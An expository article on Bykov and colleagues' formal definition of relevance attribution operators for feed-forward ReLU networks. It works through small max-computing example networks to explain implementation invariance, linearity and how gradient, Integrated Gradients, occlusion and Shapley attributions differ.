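# Relevance attribution operators: a formal definition of local explanation methods for feed-forward networks

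## Feed-forward networks and local explanations

A relevance attribution operator is a rule that takes the function a neural network computes and returns a second function, which scores each feature of an input by its relevance to the output. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues gave this definition in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) as a step toward explaining networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the journal version in 2025. Understanding the definition requires some knowledge of how a network computes its output and what researchers mean by explaining a network.

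### Layers, weights and biases

A feed-forward network passes an input through a sequence of layers in one direction to produce an output. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the pixel values of an image or the measurements in a patient's file. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

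The most widely used nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers by zero, so that ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer normally omits the ReLU, since an output may well have to be negative. For a network with one hidden layer the whole computation is

f(x) = M2 · ReLU(M1 · x + b1) + b2,

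where the matrices M1 and M2 hold the weights and the vectors b1 and b2 the biases. Training consists in adjusting these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Bykov and colleagues write f_W for the function of a network with weights W, and in what follows W covers all trained parameters, biases included.

Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate these notions with a network that anyone can work through by hand. It will serve as the running example under the name network A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units and one output, and all its biases are zero. The hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and their output weights are 1, 1 and −1:

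f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

For every possible input, Network A computes max(x1, x2), the larger of the two inputs, in a roundabout way. The last two terms, ReLU(x2) and −ReLU(−x2), always add up to x2. If x2 is positive, ReLU(x2) equals x2 and ReLU(−x2) is zero. If x2 is negative, ReLU(x2) is zero and ReLU(−x2) equals −x2, which the output weight of −1 turns back into x2. A single ReLU unit could not pass x2 through the hidden layer because it would set negative values to zero. The network's output is therefore x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When x1 is larger than x2, the ReLU adds the difference and the sum is x1. Otherwise, the ReLU is zero and the sum is x2.

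Running a particular input through the layers is called a forward pass. For the input (3, 1) it looks like this:

| Hidden unit | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Output weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x2) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The products add up to an output of 3. When one input is negative, as in (1, −2), the hidden values are 3, 0 and 2, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1, again the larger of the two inputs.

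The maximum is a practical example because image classifiers often contain max-pooling units, which pass on the largest value in a small patch of the image, as Boustany (2024) describes in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*. Two copies of network A feeding into a third give the maximum of four numbers.

### Linear pieces and gradients

A ReLU unit has two states. It is on when its sum is positive, and then it passes the sum through unchanged; otherwise it is off and its output is zero. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, express this by replacing each layer of ReLUs with a diagonal matrix that has a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off. The matrix depends on the input, but only through the pattern of on and off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network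 does nothing except multiply by fixed matrices and add fixed vectors, and the result of that is a plain linear formula with a constant:

f(x) = g1·x1 + g2·x2 + … + gd·xd + c.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A different formula applies on the other side of a boundary, but the two formulas agree along the boundary because the ReLU is continuous. A ReLU network is therefore continuous and piecewise linear. Conversely, every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network, a result that Hertrich and colleagues credit to Arora and co-authors.

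In network A, the units switch on or off along two lines, x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, which divide the plane into four parts. But the output function, max(x1, x2), has only two linear pieces. At x2 = 0, one unit switches on as another switches off, and their effects on the output cancel, so this line cannot be detected from the output function.

The gradient of a function at a given input is the list of its slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. Inside a linear piece, the slopes are the coefficients g1 to gd, which are the same at every point. Software computes them by backpropagation, which works from the output back to the input and multiplies the slopes of successive layers. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

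In large networks the pieces can be very small. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that the number of places where the gradient jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of layers. When they fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the score for "barbell" changed much more quickly from frame to frame than the score did.

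A function has no gradient at a boundary where it bends, because the slopes on the two sides differ. The ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, and any value from 0 to 1 is a mathematically legitimate substitute for the gradient at zero. Software has to use one of these values, and TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, the common programming libraries for neural networks, all use 0, according to Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. The maximum of several numbers has the same problem when the largest numbers are tied. Boustany wrote two programs for the maximum of four numbers and computed the gradient of each at (1, 1, 1, 1). One returned (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other returned 0.25 for each number.

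In theory this hardly matters, because the boundaries take up no volume and a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one. Several results about relevance likewise hold only "almost everywhere", the mathematical term for this kind of exception. In practice computers round numbers, so values land exactly on a boundary more often. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of the weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and tested each on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With 32-bit numbers, 40% of the settings produced at least one gradient that depended on whether the slope at zero was 0 or 1. With 64-bit numbers, none did. These were gradients with respect to the weights, which are used in training, so the percentages do not apply to explanations. But ties among the inputs also occur, for instance where a max-pooling unit covers a patch of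 identical pixels.

### Operators

An operator takes a function as input and returns a function, whereas an ordinary function takes and returns numbers or lists of numbers. The standard example is differentiation. Given the function t², it returns the function 2t, which can be evaluated at any t. Given a function of d features, it returns a function with d outputs, one slope per feature. An explanation that scores every feature also has d outputs, one score per feature.

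Backpropagation differs from mathematical differentiation, which depends only on the function being differentiated. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) point out in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* that backpropagation acts on programs, and that several programs can compute the same function. For example, ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t) for every t, because the first term is zero when t is positive and the two terms cancel when t is negative. Yet at t = 0, TensorFlow returns a slope of 0 for ReLU(t) and 1 for ReLU(−t) + t. Mathematical differentiation cannot produce this discrepancy because both expressions define the same function. Bolte and Pauwels prove that, trivial cases aside, no operator on functions can reproduce what backpropagation returns at such points.

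The two procedures agree away from the bends, so the difference between them matters little to a user who wants a gradient. But it shows that a rule can depend on how a function is built as well as on which function it is. Bykov and colleagues allow for this in their definition by letting relevance depend directly on the weights.

### Explaining a single prediction

A classification network has one output per class, called a class score or logit. Samek and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many networks then convert the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, logits of 3 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.12. These numbers add up to one and are called probabilities, though Bykov and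 colleagues caution that they do not represent actual probabilities. A value of 0.88 does not guarantee that the network is right in 88 out of 100 such cases.

An explanation of a classification can target either a logit or a softmax value, and the choice can change the explanation. Softmax values depend only on the differences between logits, so an image patch that lowers the logit for "dog" raises the probability of "cat" even if it leaves the logit for "cat" unchanged. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either choice, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of one target class. The logit is more convenient for ReLU networks because it is piecewise linear and the softmax value is not. Unless stated otherwise, "output function" below means the map from the input to one such score.

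A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the features that contributed to the decision in the given example. It usually assigns each feature a number, called its relevance score. In many methods, a positive score means that the feature supports the output, and a negative score means that it counts against it. The terminology is not settled. Nielsen and colleagues list attribution, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms for relevance. Sarpong and Commey want to reserve "attribution" for the narrow task of dividing a single prediction among the features, because an explanation can also take other forms, such as a comparison with similar cases.

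Samek and colleagues give an example with eight features, in which a small network predicts that a batch of concrete will have low compressive strength. According to the relevance scores, the low share of cement and the concrete's below-average age count towards this prediction, while the large quantity of blast furnace slag counts against it. Eight scores fit in a bar chart, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176, which are better shown as a heatmap, a picture of the same size as the input in which colour stands for relevance. In an example from Montavon and colleagues, a network classifies a photograph as "boat" and the heatmap marks the most relevant pixels in red. In a colour image, each pixel has three scores, which can be added to get the pixel's score.

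Global explanations describe a network's general behaviour. One technique searches for the input that yields the highest possible score for a class. In medicine, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) mentions rankings of the tissue features that consistently influence the classification of tumours. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, formalise the contrast: a local method returns scores for one fixed input, whereas a global method may average such scores over all the data. Averaging can hide a feature's influence, because a feature that counts towards the diagnosis in half of the patients and equally strongly against it in the other half averages to zero. Samek and colleagues similarly note that the highest-scoring input for a class is of little use for finding out what decided a particular borderline case.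 To learn whether a classification of "healthy" rests on clinically meaningful information or on some accident of the data, a doctor needs a local explanation.

There is no agreed way to produce a local explanation. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement may be due to noise in large networks, but the difficulty also arises in network A, which has no noise. At the input (3, 1), its output is 3. If we consider only the function, this output is the value of x1, and any x2 up to 3 would have given the same result. In the forward pass, however, 2 of the 3 came through a unit that takes the difference between the inputs, and the remaining 1 came through a unit connected only to x2. It is therefore unclear how much of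 the output to credit to each input.

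## The definition of a relevance attribution operator

A definition that covers many explanation methods cannot prescribe how much of network A's output to credit to each input, because the methods disagree about exactly that. Bykov and colleagues specify only the form of an explanation. Their Definition 2.1 concerns a feed-forward network f_W with d input features and k outputs. A relevance attribution operator, written T_{x,W}, turns f_W into a relevance function R, which returns d scores for each input:

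R_W(x) = T_{x,W}[f_W](x), where f_W: ℝ^d → ℝ^k and R: ℝ^d → ℝ^d.

### Reading the formula

The symbol ℝ^d stands for the set of all lists of d numbers, so f_W: ℝ^d → ℝ^k means that the network takes d numbers and returns k. The square brackets contain the function the operator acts on, and the round brackets contain the input whose prediction needs explaining. The operator first turns the whole function f_W into the relevance function R_W. Evaluating R_W at x then gives one score for each feature of x. The subscripts of T indicate that the operator may also depend on the input x and the weights W.

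The gradient is the simplest case. Bykov and colleagues write it as T_{x,W} = ∇_x, where the subscript x means that the gradient is taken with respect to the input, not the weights. The output function of network A is max(x1, x2). Applying ∇_x to it gives a relevance function that equals (1, 0) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger. At the input (3, 1), the relevance is therefore (1, 0). The relevance function contains the explanations for all inputs, and a local explanation is its value at one of them.

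Bykov and colleagues take ∇_x to be the weak derivative, which extends the derivative to functions with bends but is defined only almost everywhere. The relevance function of network A therefore has no definite value on the line x1 = x2.

Another common rule, x ⊙ ∇_x, multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, where ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. At (3, 1) it gives (3 · 1, 1 · 0) = (3, 0). This rule uses the input both as the point at which to compute the slopes and as a factor in the product.

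Bykov and colleagues write that, under their definition, relevance depends on the input "mainly via the output function" but may also depend on x and W directly. The gradient does not need this direct dependence. Multiplication by the input uses x directly, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, uses the weights and the values of the hidden units. The formula does not express the word "mainly", since it sets no limit on how much an operator may use x and W.

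### Origin in research on uncertain explanations

The definition grew out of the problem that heatmaps normally come without any indication of how reliable they are. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) approached this problem through Bayesian neural networks. Instead of a single setting of the weights, Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior, which combines prior assumptions about the weights with evidence from the training data. Each setting drawn from the posterior defines a network with its own relevance map for the same input. The less a feature's relevance varies across these maps, the more certain it is.

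For example, suppose that the output weight of the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) in network A is an uncertain number w instead of 1. The output is then x2 + w · ReLU(x1 − x2), and its gradient at (3, 1) is (w, 1 − w). If the posterior for w ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, the relevance of x1 is positive for every draw, but the relevance of x2 ranges from 0.5 to −0.5. It is therefore uncertain whether x2 contributes positively or negatively to the output.

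The 2020 preprint does not yet contain an operator. It writes relevance as

R(x; W) = R̃(x, g(x; W)),

where g(x; W) is a list of whatever quantities the method needs. For a method based on the gradient, g is the gradient. In general, Bykov and colleagues explain, g should contain the inputs and outputs of all layers that the method uses. They also describe R as a deterministic mapping from the input and the weights to the relevance scores, which means that the same x and the same W always give the same scores. This is important for their purpose, since any variation among the maps for one input must then come from the weights.

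The operator first appeared a year later, as Definition 1 of the preprint version of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. Bykov and colleagues replaced the list g with the output function and did not comment on the change. A likely reason is that the 2021 preprint also contains a lemma about explaining the average of many networks. Such an average is a function, which can go in an operator's square brackets but which the older notation could not express.

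The 2025 journal version renumbers the definition but keeps its wording. The surrounding claims are more careful. In the 2021 abstract, Bykov and colleagues reported finding that Bayesian networks implicitly use several different prediction strategies. The journal abstract presents the diversity of explanations as a way to explore how the rationale for a prediction may vary from one draw to the next.

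Both versions stress that the framework works with any existing explanation method. This aim helps explain why the definition is so broad, because a narrower one would have tied the treatment of uncertainty to a particular family of methods.

### Outputs, features and hidden units

The types in the definition do not quite match. The network has k outputs and the relevance function returns d scores, but the formula does not specify which output the scores refer to. VGG-16, which Bykov and colleagues use in their experiments, has 1,000 outputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, three per pixel. The slopes of all outputs with respect to all features form a table of 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and a relevance map corresponds to a single row. The gradient ∇_x therefore gives a relevance function of the stated type only if k = 1.

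For a network with k outputs, one can select a single output before applying the operator. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), a paper on attribution for images and other signals, explicitly starts from the logit function f_c: ℝ^d → ℝ of a chosen class c. One can also treat the selection as part of the operator, which then receives all k outputs and selects one.

If the operator explains only one class, it matters how it chooses that class. Always choosing the same class c causes no difficulty, because output c of a sum of two networks is the sum of their outputs c. But if the operator chooses the class with the highest score, the relevance of the sum is generally not the sum of the relevances, even if the operator only computes a gradient. For example, suppose one network gives two classes the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 5. The operator explains class 1 for the first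 network and class 2 for the second, but for their sum, with scores 3 and 6, it explains only class 2. A similar problem arises with a Bayesian network, whose draws may predict different classes for the same input. Averaging their maps makes little sense unless all of them explain the same class.

The mismatch also appears in later work. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) adopt the operator for networks that classify voltage disturbances in a power grid. Their classifier returns 15 probabilities, one per type of disturbance, while the relevance function returns one score per time step of the signal. They describe each score as that time step's influence on the classifier's decision, again without a symbol for the class. The omission is harmless as long as the reader keeps track of which class the scores refer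 to. From here on, f_W again stands for a single class score.

A smaller gap is that the definition doesn't cover hidden units. Bykov and colleagues introduce it by saying that local methods attribute relevance to input features or to intermediate nodes, and they mention nodes again in their comment on it. But R returns d scores, one per input feature. For network A, which has two inputs and three hidden units, the relevance function returns two numbers, one for each input and none for the hidden units.

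A simple extension cuts the network after the hidden layer and treats the hidden values as the input of the remaining part. In network A this part computes h1 + h2 − h3, where h1, h2 and h3 are the values of the three hidden units. For the input (3, 1) these values are 2, 1 and 0, and multiplying each by its slope gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. Computing such scores requires more information than the original output function contains, because max(x1, x2) alone does not determine which hidden units a network has or how many.

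### The subscript x

Bykov and colleagues do not examine how much freedom the two subscripts of T add, but we can work this out from the formula, and the subscript x adds none.

Leave W aside for the moment and suppose that there is a separate operator T_x for every input x. To explain the prediction for x, one applies T_x to f and evaluates the resulting function at the same x. Its values at all other inputs go unused. One can therefore collect the values that do matter in a single operator S, which has no subscript:

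S[f](x) := T_x[f](x).

S takes a function and returns a function, and for every input it gives the same relevance as the separate operators did.

The product of input and gradient illustrates this. The subscripted operator for the input (3, 1) multiplies the slopes of f at any point by the fixed numbers 3 and 1. For network A, it gives (3, 0) at the point (3, 1), which is the explanation wanted. At (0, 2), where the slopes are (0, 1), it gives (0, 1). This value is not an explanation, because the explanation of (0, 2) comes from the operator for that input, which multiplies the slopes by 0 and 2 and gives (0, 2). The single operator S multiplies the slopes at each point by the coordinates of that point, so it returns (3, 0) at (3, 1) and (0, 2) at (0, 2).

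The construction also works for operators that depend on W, with W kept as a subscript of S. It preserves linearity. If every T_x turns a weighted sum of functions into the same weighted sum of their relevances, so does S, because each value of S is a value of one of the T_x.

An explanation is local because it accounts for the prediction at a particular input x, not because of the subscript. The operator receives the whole function and may use its behaviour anywhere. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to x, but it still explains the prediction at x.

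### The subscript W and implementation invariance

The subscript W does make a difference. To see this, take a second network with the same layout as network A but with the roles of the two inputs exchanged. Network B computes

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1).

This is the larger of the two inputs, by the same cancellation as in network A. So networks A and B have the same output function but different weights.

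A crude rule could score each feature by the sum of the absolute weights on its connections to the hidden layer. In network A, x1 has one such connection, of weight 1, and x2 has three, of weights −1, 1 and −1, so the scores are (1, 3). In network B they are (3, 1). The rule satisfies the definition because T_{x,W} may depend on the weights. An operator without the subscript W could not reproduce it, because it would receive max(x1, x2) in both cases and would have to return the same result. Published methods can also depend on the weights in this way. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), a paper on interactions between features, mentions a technique by Tsang and co-authors that finds interactions by examining the first layer of a feed-forward network, and notes that two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

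The literature has a name for the requirement that this crude rule violates. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks identical attributions. In the notation of the operator, the requirement is that

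if f_W = f_V, then T_{x,W}[f_W](x) = T_{x,V}[f_V](x) for every input x,

where W and V are two settings of the weights.

One can drop the subscript W exactly when this condition holds. If some operator S without the subscript gives the right relevance for every network, then f_W = f_V implies S[f_W] = S[f_V], since S receives the same function twice. Conversely, suppose that the condition holds. For each function f that at least one network computes, choose any such network, with weights W, and let S[f] be its relevance function R_W. The choice does not affect S[f], because the condition guarantees equal relevance for all networks that compute f. For functions that no network computes, S can return anything, for example zero.

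Implementation invariance usually also covers networks of different depth or width, but W in Definition 2.1 ranges over the weights of a single architecture. To cover the general case, W must also specify the architecture. The proof stays the same. Networks A and B differ only in their weights, so the question already arises within one architecture.

The two-subscript notation is better than simpler ones for stating implementation invariance. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write this axiom as (A[f1](x))_j = (A[f2](x))_j for every feature j, where A is the attribution method and f1 and f2 are functionally equivalent. If A is an operator on functions, the equation always holds, because f1 and f2 are the same function. The axiom therefore constrains only methods with access to something beyond the function, such as the weights, and the subscript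 W makes that access explicit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) avoids the problem by stating in words that the method must depend solely on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs, not on how the model implements it.

Even the gradient, as software computes it, meets the requirement only when x1 and x2 differ. If the software takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, backpropagation at the input (1, 1) returns (0, 1) for network A and (1, 0) for network B. The unit that compares the two inputs contributes nothing to the gradient there, so only the part that passes on x2 remains in network A, and only the part that passes on x1 in network B.

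### How little the definition excludes

With both subscripts available, the definition admits every rule that assigns d numbers to an input and a setting of the weights. Let r(x, W) be such a rule, however arbitrary. For each x and W, define an operator that ignores the function in its brackets and always returns the constant function with the value r(x, W). In symbols,

T_{x,W}[f](z) := r(x, W) for every function f and every input z.

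Substituting f_W and evaluating at x gives R_W(x) = r(x, W), as required. The crude rule based on connection weights therefore meets the definition. So do a rule that gives every feature of every input the score 0 and a rule that gives feature 1 the score 1, feature 2 the score 2 and so on, although neither depends on what the network computes.

The definition thus leaves open what relevance means. The 2020 preprint gives an informal criterion that blocking or removing a highly relevant node should strongly affect the prediction. A rule that scores features by their position in the list would fail this test on almost any network. Definition 2.1 includes no such criterion, and the remark that relevance depends "mainly" on the output function describes typical methods but does not exclude others.

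Chen and colleagues in effect acknowledge how general the definition is. Writing θ for the weights, they abbreviate the operator as

τ_x(θ) := T_{x,θ}[f_θ](x) = R_θ(x),

which for a fixed input is simply a map from weights to scores. The output function has disappeared from the left-hand side, and their general results about uncertainty use only τ_x. This brings them back to the view of the 2020 preprint, in which relevance was a mapping from the input and the weights.

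Chen and colleagues do require τ_x to be measurable. This guarantees that statements such as "the score of this time step is positive" have a probability when the weights are random. The condition excludes some pathological rules that exist in theory, but hardly any that a programmer would write. They argue that occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, meets the condition for ReLU networks because the activation patterns divide the possible weights into finitely many measurable regions, and the rule is measurable on each of them.

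The definition excludes rules that need information beyond x and W, or that return something other than one score per input feature. Some methods, for instance, generate random variations of the input, so two runs on the same network can give different scores. Chen and colleagues accommodate these methods by adding a random state ξ and writing τ_x(θ, ξ). A method that uses a fixed baseline input still fits the definition, because one can build the baseline into the operator.

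Such broad definitions are not unusual in this field. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* acknowledges that its own definition of an attribution method is very broad and includes many methods that do not track the importance of the inputs. Axioms, which are additional properties required of a method, narrow the set of methods, and a suitable set of axioms may leave only one. Definition 2.1 can similarly serve as a common notation for stating further conditions.

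### Function-only, weight-dependent and linear operators

Implementation invariance divides the operators into two classes. Operators that satisfy it can be called "function-only". They depend on the network only through its output function, so the subscript W can be dropped. All others are weight-dependent. For each of these, at least two networks compute the same function but receive different relevance for some input.

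Whether a method is function-only depends on its scores, not on how a program computes them. Backpropagation, for example, uses the weights, but its result is function-only except when there are ties. One therefore cannot always classify a method by glancing at its formula.

Linearity is a separate matter. An operator is linear if the relevance of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their relevances:

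T[a·f + b·g] = a·T[f] + b·T[g]

for all numbers a and b. The gradient has this property wherever f and g both have gradients. The absolute gradient, which ignores the signs of the slopes and which Bykov and colleagues use in some of their experiments, does not. Let f be the output function of network A and let g be −f. The sum of the two is zero everywhere, so its absolute gradient at (3, 1) is (0, 0). But f and g each have the absolute gradient (1, 0) there, and these add up to (2, 0).

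The table gives the relevance of the two features at the input (3, 1) under the three rules.

| Rule | Network A | Network B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | function-only, linear |
| Absolute gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | function-only, not linear |
| Total size of connection weights | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | weight-dependent |

The last row has no entry for linearity because, once an operator may depend on the weights, linearity restricts almost nothing. Take any rule r(x, W) and an input x at which the network's output is not zero, and define

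T_{x,W}[f](x) := r(x, W) · f(x) / f_W(x).

For fixed x and W, this expression is linear in f. When f is the network's own function f_W, the fraction equals 1 and the result is r(x, W). For network A at (3, 1), the rule based on connection weights becomes (1, 3) · f(3, 1) / 3, which equals (1, 3) for the network itself. If the network's output at x is zero, we can use the values of f and f_W at another input where f_W is nonzero. The construction fails only for a network whose output is zero everywhere, because a linear operator must give the zero function zero relevance.

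Linearity is therefore a substantial condition only when the operator is also independent of the weights. The lemma on averages by Bykov and colleagues assumes both, since its operator T_x is linear and does not depend on W. When a hundred sampled networks are averaged, none of their weight settings is the right subscript for the resulting function. An operator that depends only on the function needs no such subscript, so it can be applied to the average if its domain includes such averages. Definition 2.1 does not specify the domain, but Bykov and colleagues let the operator act on any weakly differentiable function in the proof of their theorem on averages.

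## The view that relevance should depend on the function alone

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and many researchers conclude that they should also receive the same explanation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue for this from the meaning of the word "attribution". To attribute an output is to assign the credit or blame for it to the input features, which does not involve layers or weights. For example, a doctor might want to know which part of a retinal image led a network to diagnose an eye disease. If the hospital switched to another network that gave the same diagnosis for every possible image, then on this view the explanations should not change.

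Explanations that depend on the weights could also reflect chance in training. If a network has more weights than its task requires, several settings of the weights may compute the same function, and the random starting values may determine which one training reaches. Training a network to return the larger of two inputs could produce network A in one run and network B in another. The crude rule based on connection weights would then rank x2 above x1 for network A and below it for network B, although their predictions are identical.

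Experiments cannot easily settle which explanations are right. A common test removes the highest-scoring pixels from an image and measures how far the class score falls. But the score may fall only because the training data contained no such damaged images. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the network or in the explanation method. They therefore began with axioms, such as implementation invariance, that can at least rule out faults in the method. Critics of implementation invariance object that an explanation should reflect how the network computes its output, as discussed in a separate section below.

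### Five function-only operators

The following five methods are function-only because their formulas contain the output function f but no weights. Four of them explicitly or implicitly compare the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. In the running example, the input is (3, 1), the output of network A is 3, and the baseline is (0, 0).

Two of the methods appeared in the previous section. The gradient, T[f](x) = ∇f(x), needs no baseline and gives (1, 0). Gradient times input, T[f](x) = x ⊙ ∇f(x), gives (3, 0). For ReLU networks, the simplest LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

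Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the feature travels:

T_i[f](x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where i is the number of the feature and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the line consists of the points (3α, α). The first input is larger at all of them except the starting point, so the average slopes are 1 and 0 and the relevance is (3, 0). Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%.

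Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output falls:

T_i[f](x) = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).

Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to f(0, 1) = 1, and setting x2 to 0 leaves it at f(3, 0) = 3, so the relevance is (2, 0).

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a game among its players. Applied to a network, the procedure starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one after another, crediting each with the change in the output. The credits depend on the order, so the procedure averages them over all possible orders. As a formula,

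T_i[f](x) = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S)].

The sum runs over all feature sets S that do not contain feature i. The input x_S has the actual values for the features in S and the baseline values for all others. The fraction in front of the brackets is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Two features allow two orders:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
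|---|---|---|
| x1 first | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 3 | f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 0 |
| x2 first | f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 2 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The relevance is therefore (2.5, 0.5). An exact computation needs the output for all 2^d combinations of actual and baseline values, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than 20 features. For larger inputs, software samples orders at random. Occlusion takes much less computation, with one additional forward pass per feature, but for an image with tens of thousands of pixels it is still far slower than computing a gradient.

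### Why the five results differ

The five methods produce four different answers for the same function because they use its slopes at different places. This is obvious for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that occlusion also amounts to multiplying a feature by an average slope. In the example, x1 rises from 0 to 3 while x2 stays at 1. The output stays constant until x1 reaches 1, then rises with slope 1. The average slope is therefore 2/3, and occlusion gives x1 a relevance of 3 · 2/3 = 2. Shapley values use the slopes along the edges of the rectangle between baseline and input, on one route through the corner (3, 0) and another through (0, 1).

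| Method | Where the slopes come from | Relevance at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | the input | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | the diagonal from baseline to input | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Occlusion | the edges that end at the input | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Shapley values | all edges, averaged over the two routes | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agree here only because network A has no biases. Without biases, the slopes of a ReLU network stay the same along any ray from the origin, so the average slope on the diagonal equals the slope at its end.

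The occlusion scores add up to 2, but removing both features lowers the output by 3. This is because x2 can partly replace x1. When only x1 is removed, the output falls to 1, the value of x2. No pair of scores can match all three removals, because the scores would have to be 2 and 0 individually but add up to 3.

Ancona and colleagues turn this into a general test, which they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. They prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods that propagate scores through the layers satisfy the condition for every n only if the model is linear, in which case they all give the same scores.

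They also tested the methods on real networks by drawing 100 random sets of features of each size and correlating the summed scores with the actual changes in output. Occlusion did best for single features and became steadily worse as the sets grew. On one shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods agreed, because each word contributed almost independently of its context. On a network for handwritten digits, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. A user who wants to find a few decisive pixels may therefore prefer occlusion, while Integrated Gradients is better suited to pixels that matter mostly in combination.

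### The axioms for Integrated Gradients

Implementation invariance thus leaves the choice among these methods open. Sundararajan and colleagues add five further axioms:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity(b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets the score 0.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
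- Linearity: the method is a linear operator, as defined above.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the function, and both have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The gradient violates Sensitivity(a). "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows this with the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 with baseline 0, the output has changed by 1, but the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the feature no relevance. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output.

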